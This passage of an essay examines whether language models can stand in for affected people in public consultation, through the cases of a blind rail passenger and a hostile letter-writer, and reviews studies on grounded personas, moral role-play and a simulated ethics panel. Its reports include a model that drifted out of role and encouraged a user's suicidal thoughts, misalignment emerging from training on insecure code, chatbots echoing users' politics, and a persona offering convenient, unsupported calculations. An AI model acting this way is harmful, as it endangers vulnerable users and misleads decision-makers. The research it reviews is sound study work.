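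The council could detect the caricature without meeting any passengers. It could ask the model for the same speech from "a person" and check how much of the difference between the two speeches was about blindness. That comparison could easily miss the idealised portrayal of Ruth, because the models make people just as cheerful when the prompt doesn't specify who they are.

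## What affected people can say that a simulation cannot

People misjudge one another too, so a simulated Ruth doesn't have to be perfect to do as well as a well-meaning councillor. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether trying to take someone's perspective helps people know what that person thinks or feels. The experiments found no consistent evidence that it does, but asking the person helped a great deal.

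### Imagining and asking

Of 336 people who read descriptions of the tests, 68% predicted that participants would be more accurate if they were told to imagine themselves in the other person's position.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers by naming the emotion in a photograph, telling real smiles from fake ones, or deciding whether someone was lying. One group received the standard instruction to imagine being the person in the picture or video, and a control group received no special instruction. The first group reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective, but they were slightly less accurate. The next nine experiments asked people to predict the tastes and opinions of partners, friends or strangers, and the instruction didn't help either. Over all 25 experiments, the instruction lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

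The instruction did make people less self-centred in some tests. For example, they were less likely to assume that a character in a false-belief story shared their knowledge. But setting aside their own view improves people's guesses only if they replace it with something more accurate.

The last experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some used any method they liked, and some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements. One group asked about all 20, and two groups each asked about a different half.

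| Method | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error, in scale points | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asking about half | 7.43 and 6.35 | 1.15 and 1.21 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asking about all | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

People unsurprisingly predict answers better after hearing them, though they still had to turn a conversation into numbers. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The statements came from a list designed so that one opinion would reveal little about another. The participants also had little idea how much asking had helped, since every group greatly overestimated its score. A councillor who asked Ruth only about the app might therefore be just as confident that she understood Ruth's view of the station.

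The control groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought, so the experiments don't show that thinking about other people is useless. Eyal and colleagues suggest that it might remind a politician to use what he already knows about citizens' views, but it doesn't make that knowledge more accurate. A model told to speak as Ruth is in a similar position. It has far more text to draw on than any councillor, but that text may include nothing from her.

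### Doubts about changing places

Some philosophers think there is a deeper problem than missing information. In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1997) argued that we cannot understand other people's experiences by imagining ourselves in their place, because our life histories and social positions differ too much. Ford (2004) describes one of Young's examples, a mother and daughter who cannot exchange standpoints. The mother remembers being a daughter, but she was another woman's daughter, a generation earlier.

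Young also discussed a telephone survey that Oregon used when deciding which treatments its public health plan would cover. People without disabilities put a low value on life with a disability, and Young thought they were reporting their own fears. She recommended asking questions, listening, and accepting that one cannot fully understand the other person's experience. La Caze, in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other* (2008), finds problems with how Young develops this idea and argues that it becomes more complicated once we consider what people owe to themselves as well as to others.

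Catriona Mackenzie and Jackie Leach Scully argued in *Moral Imagination, Disability and Embodiment* (2007) that imagination depends on the experience of living in a particular body. A sighted person who imagines being blind tends to remove sight from her own life and leave the rest unchanged, as the councillor did when she shut her eyes. Mackenzie and Scully thought imagination could still widen our sympathies and make us question our assumptions about what a good life requires, but they did not think it could put us in the other person's place.

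Other philosophers hold that people can imagine more than sceptics allow. Even if they are right, anyone imagining Ruth's life would still need accurate information about it, and Ruth is the obvious source. A language model may have an advantage in having no bodily habits to project onto her, but it learned about blindness partly from sighted people, and Wang and colleagues found that models' simulated speakers often resembled outsiders' imitations.

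In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), Linda Alcoff argued that when one person speaks for another, even accurately, the speaker's social position affects what listeners take the words to mean and whether they believe them. Privileged people who speak for less privileged people can reinforce the habit of not listening to them. Alcoff did not conclude that everyone should speak only for themselves, since that would sometimes abandon people who would otherwise go unheard. She asked speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at its effects. A model that misrepresents Ruth can't be held to account as a councillor can, for example by having to apologise at the next meeting, so somebody on the council has to take responsibility for having used it.

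### Researchers who interviewed a model

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers to compare simulated interviews with real ones they had conducted. The researchers' topics included gig work, disability and life in care homes. Each researcher brought a transcript from a recent study, described a participant to GPT-4-turbo, and spent 30 to 45 minutes interviewing the simulated version.

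At first, many of the researchers were surprised by how familiar the answers sounded. One had interviewed older adults, and the model's answers included their complaint about having little control over daily routines in care homes. Another found no serious factual errors. After several more questions, though, the researchers began to notice differences, which Kapania and colleagues group into six limits.

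The model's answers lacked palpability, meaning the particular people, places and events that make an account concrete. A real driver for a ride-hailing app had described his car breaking down on a Saturday evening, while the model tended to produce tidy lists of concerns. It mentioned an "unsafe neighborhood" without the details a researcher would need to study how race and gender affect drivers' safety. Some researchers got it to produce anecdotes but then wondered what an invented anecdote could be evidence of.

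It was also unclear whose point of view the model was giving. One simulated worker listed benefits of workplace software that managers hear about but workers don't necessarily experience. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned about drivers from a drivers' forum or from Uber's own website, or which year its information described. When one researcher asked about "experiences" instead of "concerns" with information in an app, the tone of the answers changed to match.

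A third limit was the researcher's influence. The researcher decides exactly whom to interview and can rerun the prompt until the answer fits. Recruiting real people involves choices too, but those who turn up may not be what the researcher expected.

Simulation also removed the participants' consent and their ability to affect the research. Real participants object to questions, refuse to answer them, and have their own aims. One researcher had assumed that drivers got too little information from their apps, but some drivers told her they got all they needed about their work history. The model was much less likely to challenge a question unless told to. It may also discuss something a real person would have kept private, and the people whose online posts helped train it never agreed to be interviewed.

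The researchers worried that simulations would replace the views of less powerful groups with stereotypes or with polite, acceptable opinions. One researcher had interviewed occupational therapists who work with people with dementia. In the first interview, the therapists gave the recommended answer, that they try not to separate these patients from others. By the fourth day, they said they often had to. The researcher expected a model to give only the first answer.

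Universities and companies may stop paying for interviews with affected people if they come to think that a model can do the same work in an afternoon. Communities that already distrust researchers may also trust them less if they learn that a model has answered in their place.

Kapania and colleagues use the term "surrogate effect" for what happens when a model replaces participants. They borrow it from *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), in which Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora argue that machines presented as substitutes for human labour often hide the people who make them work. A simulated driver depends on what drivers have written online and on workers, often badly paid, who label data and correct the model's errors. It then replaces drivers who could have spoken for themselves and who get little in return.

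This study is good evidence of what experienced interviewers find missing from simulations, but it doesn't measure how often simulations go wrong. The researchers knew they were talking to a model, and they had a professional interest in the value of real interviews. They also used one model from early 2024 with a short description of each participant. A newer model with more information might well give more concrete answers and object to bad questions. The lack of consent would be much harder to fix this way, because the researcher can still delete a simulated refusal.

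### Building a simulation from what people have said

Grounding means building a simulated voice from what real people have said, for example in interviews or surveys. It is the obvious reply to both Eyal and Kapania because it gives the model information from the person.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested such simulations with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test, and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything but the interview, showing how consistently people answer the same questions.

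In a revised analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's survey answers from different kinds of information about them. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
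| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With only demographic details, the model's predictions were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and the survey closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of those predictions and the consistency of people's own answers. It also made the simulations more individual. With only demographic details, the model's answers matched those it gave when it knew nothing about the person (75%) more often than they matched the person's own (61%). With the interview and survey, they matched the person's own answers more often (73% against 64%).

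According to Park and colleagues, participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This fits the experiment with couples, in which asking about one opinion did not help with unrelated ones. A long interview covers more subjects, and many survey answers are related. Even when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

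Grounding did not help with the games, in which people decided how much money to share, or whether to trust or cooperate with someone. The best-informed simulations were no closer to people's choices than a prediction that everyone would make the average choice. On average, the simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to those that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is involved. (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.)

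Results from the Netherlands were less encouraging. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel of Dutch households that answers surveys year after year. For each of two tasks, they built personas of 500 people from their background details and answers before 2023, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predict later answers.

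When models predicted answers to the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% with no personal information. It matched 53.1% when given a summary of each person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers in full. Gemini did best, with 53.6%. The personas did much better at reproducing how answers were spread across a population. The distance from the real distribution fell from 0.530 to about 0.30, on a scale where 0 means identical.

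These percentages can't be compared directly with Park and colleagues' results because the questions and models differed, and Jia and colleagues didn't measure how consistently the same people would have answered after two weeks. Still, the personas did worst where a council would most need help. They were most accurate for people whose answers were common and least accurate for those whose answers were rare. They were also weaker on personality, leisure and social life, which depend more on lived experience (what a person knows from having been in a situation). Ruth's reasons for wanting the clerk are that kind of knowledge, and few other people in a national survey would share them.

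Both studies mostly compared answers to fixed questions, but a council also needs to hear about things it hasn't asked about. *InterviewSim* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It builds simulations of real people from public interviews and compares the simulations' answers with interview answers the model has not seen.

A third kind of grounding uses published research about a group. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present Rehearsim, which finds academic papers about a population, writes profiles based on them, and has GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 answer interview questions as the people profiled. Users can check which paper each part of a profile came from. Rehearsim is meant for practising before real interviews, and the researchers did not test whether its answers matched real people's.

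Twenty-one researchers tried the system on their own projects, and 17 changed their plans. One was studying why people use AI for some tasks and not others, and had not considered recruiting people who avoid AI until the system suggested it. Another noticed that none of the simulated participants had mentioned accountability and added a question about it. So a simulation can help people notice who or what is missing, even if nobody knows how accurate it is.

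But the complaints were much like those in Kapania's study, even though this study used newer models and based its profiles on published evidence. Nine of the 21 said that the simulated interviews were too easy or lacked the difficulties of real ones. A researcher who works with deaf and hard-of-hearing people found the model's language too advanced, so she could not practise rephrasing her questions. Complete, cooperative answers could also make a badly worded question look like a good one. Another researcher ignored a surprising theme because it came from an AI, though she would have followed it up if a person had raised it. One participant pointed out that when the model contradicts what you believe about an unfamiliar subject, you can't easily tell whether you or the model is wrong.

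### Words, attitudes and trade-offs

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, distinguishes three levels at which a model might reproduce someone's moral judgement. Lexical mimicry uses the words and stories that people associate with a group. Attitudinal mimicry matches a group's average answers on surveys. Structural reconstruction reproduces how people weigh considerations, including their priorities, their disagreements with one another, and their responses to conflicting interests or a reworded problem. Neuman holds that only structural reconstruction would justify treating a persona as a serious simulation of someone's moral reasoning.

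A model can easily imitate words, and this may be much of what Kapania's researchers recognised in the first few minutes. There is also good evidence that grounded models can imitate attitudes. Park and colleagues predicted the answers of individuals as well as groups, which is more than Neuman's definition requires.

The evidence for structural reconstruction is much weaker. Jia and colleagues sorted the real respondents into clusters with similar patterns of answers, then did the same with their personas. The two sets of clusters agreed barely more than chance. In Park and colleagues' study, simulated people's opinions were too strongly correlated. The average correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 among real people, 0.36 in simulations based on demographics, and 0.21 in those based on interviews and surveys. Using interviews and surveys removed more than half of the excess,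 but a simulated person was still less likely than a real one to hold an unexpected combination of views.

Park and colleagues also ran five psychology experiments that tested whether a change to a situation alters people's judgements, such as how much they blame someone who meant to cause harm. Relative to the spread of their answers, the best-informed simulated people typically reacted 4.9 times as strongly as real people. They predicted well which experiments would have larger effects, but a council that relied on them could badly overestimate how much a small change to its plan would please or upset passengers.

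Neuman proposes a more direct test that gives people and matching personas the same dilemmas and compares their reasons, their confidence, and how much their answers change when they have something to gain or lose. He particularly recommends including people whose circumstances suggest conflicting views, such as a poor conservative or a wealthy woman, because no single stereotype predicts their views. Neither Park and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues ran such a test.

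Such a test could offer Ruth a choice between keeping the clerk on the platform until six and having a telephone helpline until midnight. A model might infer from her interview that she values both the clerk and her independence. To predict her choice, it would also need information about how much of one she would give up for the other, which she may not decide until somebody asks her.

### Why an accurate simulation would not be a consultation

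Neuman argues that even if a future model passed every such test and predicted Ruth's choices perfectly, a government that asked the model would still not have consulted her, because people have political standing as well as opinions. Asking a model what a community would say, which he calls "technocratic ventriloquism", can't fulfil a government's duty to consult that community.

This argument is separate from those about accuracy, and better models do not weaken it. If Ruth speaks to the council herself, she can correct its account of her, object to how much weight it gives her, or refuse to discuss the two options on offer. She can also change her mind after hearing what the treasurer says. A perfect simulation might predict all of this, but it would give her no control over what the council did in her name.

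One objection is that real consultations are often poor. The people who attend an evening meeting are those with the time and confidence to speak, and a simulation might raise concerns that none of them share. Elected councillors also routinely represent residents without asking each of them about every decision. Neuman thinks validated simulations could help officials identify who will experience a proposal differently and anticipate their objections, provided that the people affected can correct the results and take part in the decision. When turnout is poor, the council has reason to look for the passengers who are missing, and a simulation might help it work out who they are.

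His argument also applies only where there is a duty to consult. A councillor thinking over the plan on the way home owes Ruth an honest effort to understand her, and an accurate simulation could help with that. When the council votes on whether to remove the clerk, it also owes her a chance to influence the decision, because she will have to live with the result.

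## Keeping one's own judgement while speaking as someone else

Some of the people a decision affects hold views that nobody should act on. Suppose a man named Derek writes to the council about the ticket office. He wants it closed, and he doesn't want the clerk on the platform either, because the clerk helps asylum seekers from a nearby hostel and Derek would rather they stayed off the trains.

The councillor still has reasons to imagine the matter as Derek sees it. She will have to answer him at the public meeting, and she may find another worry behind the hostility, such as being alone on the platform after dark, which having a clerk there would ease. Coplan's condition of self-other differentiation requires that afterwards she can explain what Derek wants and why, and still believe that asylum seekers have as much right to catch a train as he has. If she ends up resenting the hostel, she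 has adopted Derek's view as well as understanding it.

### Empathy with views one rejects

Bailey (2021), in *Empathy with vicious perspectives?*, argues that virtue seems both to rule out empathy with bad attitudes and to require it. The case for ruling it out uses the philosopher John McDowell's account of virtue, on which a virtuous person who passes an unguarded stall of expensive pears feels no temptation to steal one. Bailey uses "empathy" to mean coming to feel about a situation roughly as another person does. To empathise with someone tempted to steal, the virtuous person would have to find the theft tempting, and her virtue prevents that. She may still be good at predicting what thieves do, but only from general knowledge about them.

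But people sometimes need others to see why a bad option appeals to them. Bailey imagines someone who knows that a sloppy process at their factory could kill people, but is tempted to stay silent and keep a comfortable job. A friend who could see no appeal in staying silent would leave that person feeling more alone. If virtuous people are good at meeting others' needs, they should be able to offer this kind of understanding.

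Bailey considers two solutions. A virtuous person might have a "home sensibility" that guides her own actions, and borrow other people's sensibilities only to empathise with them. This seems to permit too much, since she could then vicariously enjoy the thought of a murder. Alternatively, virtuous people might leave this kind of empathy to people with more faults, which means accepting that a virtuous person's response to a need is not always the best one.

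Morton (2011), in *Empathy for the Devil*, gives an example of how taking another person's perspective can go wrong. A man with a violent temper attacks a slow, well-groomed co-worker. His wife arrives with lunch and is taken aback, but she is practised at following his point of view and soon sees what set him off. The reasons she finds for his attack become her own, and she grabs the co-worker by the tie so that her husband can hit him.

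A man who visits the husband in prison makes the opposite mistake. He feels he understands the assault after comparing it to his own rude remark to a taxi driver. He keeps his principles, but Morton suspects the two acts are too different for the comparison to explain much. Morton calls this false understanding pseudo-empathy.

Morton thinks a better comparison could come from an innocent act. When someone commits an atrocity, we are often puzzled by how they got past a barrier that stops most people, and people get past barriers for harmless reasons too. One of his characters cannot bear to pick up after her dog until she learns to imagine the mess as spilled cake. The councillor might likewise remember how she stopped listening to a neighbour once she decided he was a crank, and so understand how Derek stopped seeing the hostel's residents as passengers.

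The puzzle depends on a demanding idea of virtue and on the disputed assumption that empathy requires shared feeling. If empathy does not require it, the councillor could understand Derek's view without being drawn to it. But Morton's example is a reason for caution, because the wife did not intend to take her husband's side.

### Characters that models play badly

Training a chatbot to be decent may limit the characters it can play. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model deducted points for anything out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models did particularly badly with deceitful and manipulative characters, often replacing their scheming with open aggression.

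Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, and models with more of that training were particularly bad at playing villains. Scheming may also be harder to write than kindness. Whatever the cause, a model could portray Derek as a man who shouts abuse, when the real Derek might write a polite letter about value for money. The councillors would then be prepared for the wrong argument.

### What could count as a model's own view

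The councillor can return to her own view, but it is less obvious what a language model would return to. The most likely candidate is the assistant persona, which the model uses when nobody has assigned it another role. This persona would be the model's equivalent of Bailey's home sensibility.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this persona inside three open models by recording their activations in 275 roles and in their default state. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the default assistant, with consultants and reviewers near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. Pushing the activations away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to identify as someone else.

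The models also drifted from their default standpoint during conversations without such interference, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their usual range reduced such behaviour.

A model's default choices can also affect how it plays a role. *ANIMASK* (2026) compares characters' decisions in simulated stories with the decisions the same model makes without the persona. These differed at about one in four decision points. At those points, the persona determined the action 54% to 68% of the time for five of the six models, and 36% of the time for Gemini.

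The assistant's view could serve as the model's own judgement if it reliably guided the model's decisions after the model had finished speaking as Derek. This could be true even if, as a sceptic might argue, the assistant is only another character that post-training taught the model to play.

### Stability within a role and change between roles

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measures how personas change models' moral answers. It uses the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored questions asking people to rate moral considerations and statements about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity on a scale from 0 to 5. Fifteen models answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas.

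Moral robustness is how consistently a model answers while playing the same persona. If σₚq is the standard deviation of persona p's repeated answers to question q, then robustness R is one divided by the average of these deviations over all personas P and questions Q:

σ̄ = (1 / |P||Q|) Σₚ Σq σₚq

R = 1 / σ̄

Moral susceptibility is how much the answers change from one persona to another. If μₚq is persona p's average answer to question q, and μ̄q is the average of those over all personas, then susceptibility S is:

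τq = √[(1 / |P|) Σₚ (μₚq − μ̄q)²]

S = (1 / |Q|) Σq τq

Suppose a model answers one question about respect for authority three times as each of two personas (the numbers are invented):

| Persona | Answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired sergeant | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Punk musician | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The standard deviations average 0.5, so R is 2. The personas' averages are each 1.5 points from their midpoint of 2.5, so S is 1.5. A model that answered 3 every time for both personas would be perfectly robust, with an S of 0, but it would not be taking anyone's perspective.

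Here are the results for some of the models, with the average standard deviation worked out from R:

| Model | Robustness (R) | Average standard deviation | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

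The most robust model scored about 33 times as high as the least robust, and model family explained nearly all of the variation. Susceptibility varied much less, with the highest score 1.6 times the lowest. Robustness and susceptibility were almost unrelated across models.

The differences in robustness are smaller than they look. R divides by the standard deviation, so it becomes very large as the deviation approaches zero. Even DeepSeek V3's answers typically varied by less than a third of a point. The researchers also used a temperature of 0.1, which makes any model more repetitive. A very high score may partly reflect the kind of overconfidence that Lutz and colleagues found in Llama-3.3-70B's survey answers.

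Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly determines robustness and that pre-training, the original training on human writing, mainly determines susceptibility. Two of them, Costa and Vicente, later found in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that further training can change both. They trained four models on insecure code, which tends to make models behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Susceptibility rose by an average of 70%, and robustness fell by 75%. Robustness also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the loss did not depend on the code being insecure.

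As the models became more susceptible, their characters became cruder, and the models did not get better at perspective-taking. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, up from 19%. Neither score measures whether a persona's answers match those of real people like the one described.

### Returning to one's own view

A good perspective-taker should change its answers when it takes on a role and go back to its own when the role ends. The benchmark tests the first of these. One persona, for example, raised the models' average rating for authority from 2.55 to 4.58 and for purity from 1.95 to 4.40. But the answers without a persona came from separate prompts, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models go back to their own answers after playing a role.

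To test whether a model returns to its own view after playing a role, researchers could have it speak as Derek for several turns, end the role, and ask for its own view in the same conversation. Suppose the model normally rates a statement about putting one's own group first 2 out of 5, and Derek rates it 5. A 2 afterwards would suggest that the model had kept its own view, while a 4 would suggest that playing Derek had shifted its answer. The normal rating should come from other conversations, because a model that could see its earlier answer might repeat it. Some of those conversations should quote Derek's speech, to separate the effect of playing him from the effect of reading his words.

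The closest evidence concerns identity. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal assistant called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that had started to refer to Paul as someone else. After the first turn, a software fault had dropped the instruction to be Paul but kept the conversation. In a reconstruction, the assistant failed in 37 of 40 sessions when the instruction was missing and automated checks had come before the user's message. It failed in none of the 20 sessions where the instruction was present on every turn.

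The assistant never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions that began with a conversation in which it spoke to a person as Paul, even without the instruction. Removing an instruction therefore does not always end a role. In another test without the instruction, the assistant seemed to respond normally but said it was Claude in all ten sessions when asked who was speaking. A council that asked a model to stop being Derek could not tell from the model's manner whether it had stopped.

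Models may also return to their default over long dialogues when they are supposed to stay in role, a tendency *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found in seven models. None of this shows what happens to a model's moral views when a role ends. For now, a council that wants the assistant's assessment would do better to ask for it in a new conversation and include Derek's speech as a document.

### Reasons that suit the speaker

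To keep its own judgement, a model would also need reasons that do not simply follow the identity in the prompt. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), an early study of the reasons models give, tested models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families. Each prompt described an act, gave a liberal or conservative identity, and stated whether the act was moral or immoral. The model only had to explain why.

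Simmons then counted the words associated with each moral foundation. Liberal prompts generally produced more language about care and fairness, and conservative prompts more about loyalty, authority and purity, consistent with research on American voters. Only 11 of 60 comparisons showed the opposite pattern, all by less than one point. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports the same difference in newer models, including GPT-4o.

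*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites moral mimicry as a sign that models adapt their reasons to a prompter's identity and lack a stable framework. Simmons's experiment is weak evidence for this, because the prompts assigned the identity and the models did as asked. The prompts also fixed the verdict, so the experiment could not test whether a model's reasons affect its choices. Simmons also mentions research in which chatbots repeated users' political views back to them, which is more worrying because nobody had asked those models to play a role.

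### Lofty reasons and the choices they accompany

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons 13 models gave with the choices they made in more than 600 responses to six dilemmas, including Kohlberg's case of the husband and the druggist. Other models scored the responses on Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from avoiding punishment at Stage 1, through upholding social rules at Stage 4, to abstract principles such as universal rights at Stages 5 and 6.

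Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of people's. Only 10% of the responses were at Stage 4, where about half of people are. Asking the models to respond as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. A response would show this mismatch if it said that human life matters more than any property, then told the husband not to steal the drug because stealing is illegal. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

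Kasat and colleagues interpret these results as "moral ventriloquism", in which models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without doing the reasoning. If they are right, a model could give the assistant's reasons for rejecting Derek's proposal in the same way it gives Derek's reasons for making it, without either set of reasons guiding its decision.

The high scores are weak evidence for this, because post-training rewards answers that appeal to rights and dignity, and Kohlberg's scale ranks such answers highest. The researchers acknowledge that this could make their argument circular. They also treat models' similar scores across dilemmas as a sign that the models ignore the details. But someone who reasons carefully from rights could get the same score on a dilemma about a runaway trolley and one about a broken promise.

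The mismatches matter more, but it is hard to tell how many are real. Part of the analysis treats breaking a rule as the principled choice, but Kohlberg's stages classify a person's reasons, and a principled person may have good reasons to keep a rule. Nearly all the models followed the rule in the dilemma about a doctor telling the truth and broke it in the one about stolen food, which could reflect sensible differences between the cases. Overall, reasons and choices were strongly associated (0.61, where 1 is a perfect association).

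So stated reasons may guide many of the models' choices but not others. Or a model may learn which reasons and choices usually go with a dilemma, so that the two agree even though neither affects the other. Evidence from inside models doesn't yet settle this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes earlier work that read moral foundations from models' activations, but information can be present in a model without affecting its decision.

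Kasat and colleagues propose testing models on pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer is the wrong one. The council could use a simpler test. If the assistant says the clerk should stay because Ruth cannot make out the loudspeakers, the council could tell it in a new conversation that engineers have fixed the loudspeakers. An assistant guided by that reason should now be less sure that the clerk should stay, or have another reason for keeping him.

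## Whether hearing simulated stakeholders changes a judgement

Hospital ethics committees include people with different viewpoints in the hope that each will affect the recommendation. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) simulated such a panel with ADEPT, a program in which one language model plays every member. The personas debate a medical dilemma and then vote, so one can test whether changing the members changes the decision.

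### Six personas and 32 ventilators

In the scenario, an invented group of English hospitals expects 58 adults to need a ventilator within 72 hours but has only 32 machines. The panel must recommend one of four rules, all of which use a score that predicts each patient's chance of survival. (The names are shorthand.)

- **Reassess and withdraw.** The patients with the best scores get the ventilators. The hospitals check them every 48 hours and may move a ventilator from someone whose score has worsened to another patient.
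- **Lottery for ties.** The hospitals rank patients by score. If several tie for the last ventilator, a lottery decides, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
- **Allocate once.** Patients keep their ventilators unless they die or further treatment becomes futile. The hospitals may not move a ventilator to help someone else.
- **Bonus for key workers.** This is the same as reassessing and withdrawing, with an extra point for health staff and people who run essential infrastructure.

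OpenAI's o3 played six personas. Each had a file that listed its principles, the questions it would ask, its decision criteria and the arguments it must not use. The personas made opening statements, answered one another and voted in secret.

Zohny ran two debates. Both included a disability-rights advocate, an intensive care nurse, a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. In one debate, the other two seats went to a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who emphasises relationships and vulnerability. In the other, they went to a legal arbiter and a deontologist, who holds that some duties apply whatever the results. The votes were as follows:

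| Rule | With the Catholic bioethicist and care ethicist | With the legal arbiter and deontologist |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess and withdraw | 2: nurse, consequentialist | 0 |
| Lottery for ties | 4: disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | 4: disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter |
| Allocate once | 0 | 2: virtue ethicist, deontologist |
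| Bonus for key workers | 0 | 0 |

The lottery won by four votes to two in both debates, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. The nurse and the consequentialist switched to it from reassessing and withdrawing, while the virtue ethicist switched from it to allocating once. Three of the four personas who took part in both debates changed their votes, although the paper's abstract says all four did.

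### What the advocate and the nurse contributed

The disability-rights advocate objected to the survival scores that all four rules use. It argued that researchers had validated the scores on people without disabilities, so a long-standing kidney or breathing problem could make a disabled patient look closer to death than they were. Zohny says this claim would need checking, but that the advocate correctly cited national guidance against using frailty scores for disabled people under 65. The advocate also proposed recalibrating the scores and using a lottery for the main allocation.

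The simulated nurse agreed that moving ventilators between patients damages trust, but pointed out that trust also suffers when staff tell a family there is no ventilator while a patient with almost no chance of recovery is using one. It proposed giving each patient a trial of five to seven days, with adjustments for disability.

None of these proposals was among the four rules, so the panel exercised some moral imagination. But the personas could vote only for the original rules, so suggesting a longer trial or a recalibrated score could affect the result only by making one of those rules look better or worse. If a council used the same procedure for its ticket office, a simulated Ruth could suggest putting the clerk on the platform, but the panel would still have to choose between closing the office and paying to keep it open.

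Zohny wrote the personas from philosophical works, laws, professional guidance and published accounts of stakeholders' views. The nurse's file instructs the model to draw on "lived bedside experience", but its sources are documents such as national standards for intensive care. A real nurse might well say what the simulated nurse said about families, but the debate provides no evidence of whether one would. The accuracy of simulated stakeholders needs to be tested separately.

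The persona files also partly determine the votes. The deontologist must not trade one person's rights for another's gain, which almost rules out moving a ventilator between patients. The advocate must reject any option that discriminates. When these two personas vote against withdrawal, they are mostly following instructions, so the votes of the nurse and the consequentialist are better tests of whether the debate changed anything.

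The consequentialist's reasons for changing its mind are hard to trust. In the first debate, it calculated that reassessing and withdrawing would save six to nine more people than fixed allocation. In the second, it estimated that the lottery's benefits for public trust, legal costs and keeping staff were worth about 75 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health), and that they outweighed this rule's small advantage in survivors. It gave no data for either calculation. Zohny calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient". He also found that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately.

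Several personas supported the lottery because they assumed it prevented the hospitals from moving ventilators between patients, but the rule as written does not mention withdrawal. The virtue ethicist came closest to noticing this when it said, in the second debate, that only a one-time allocation would guarantee patients their ventilators. One model wrote every speech, so an unsupported assumption could easily recur across them. Six people reading the rule separately might have been more likely to question it.

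### Whether the new members changed the votes

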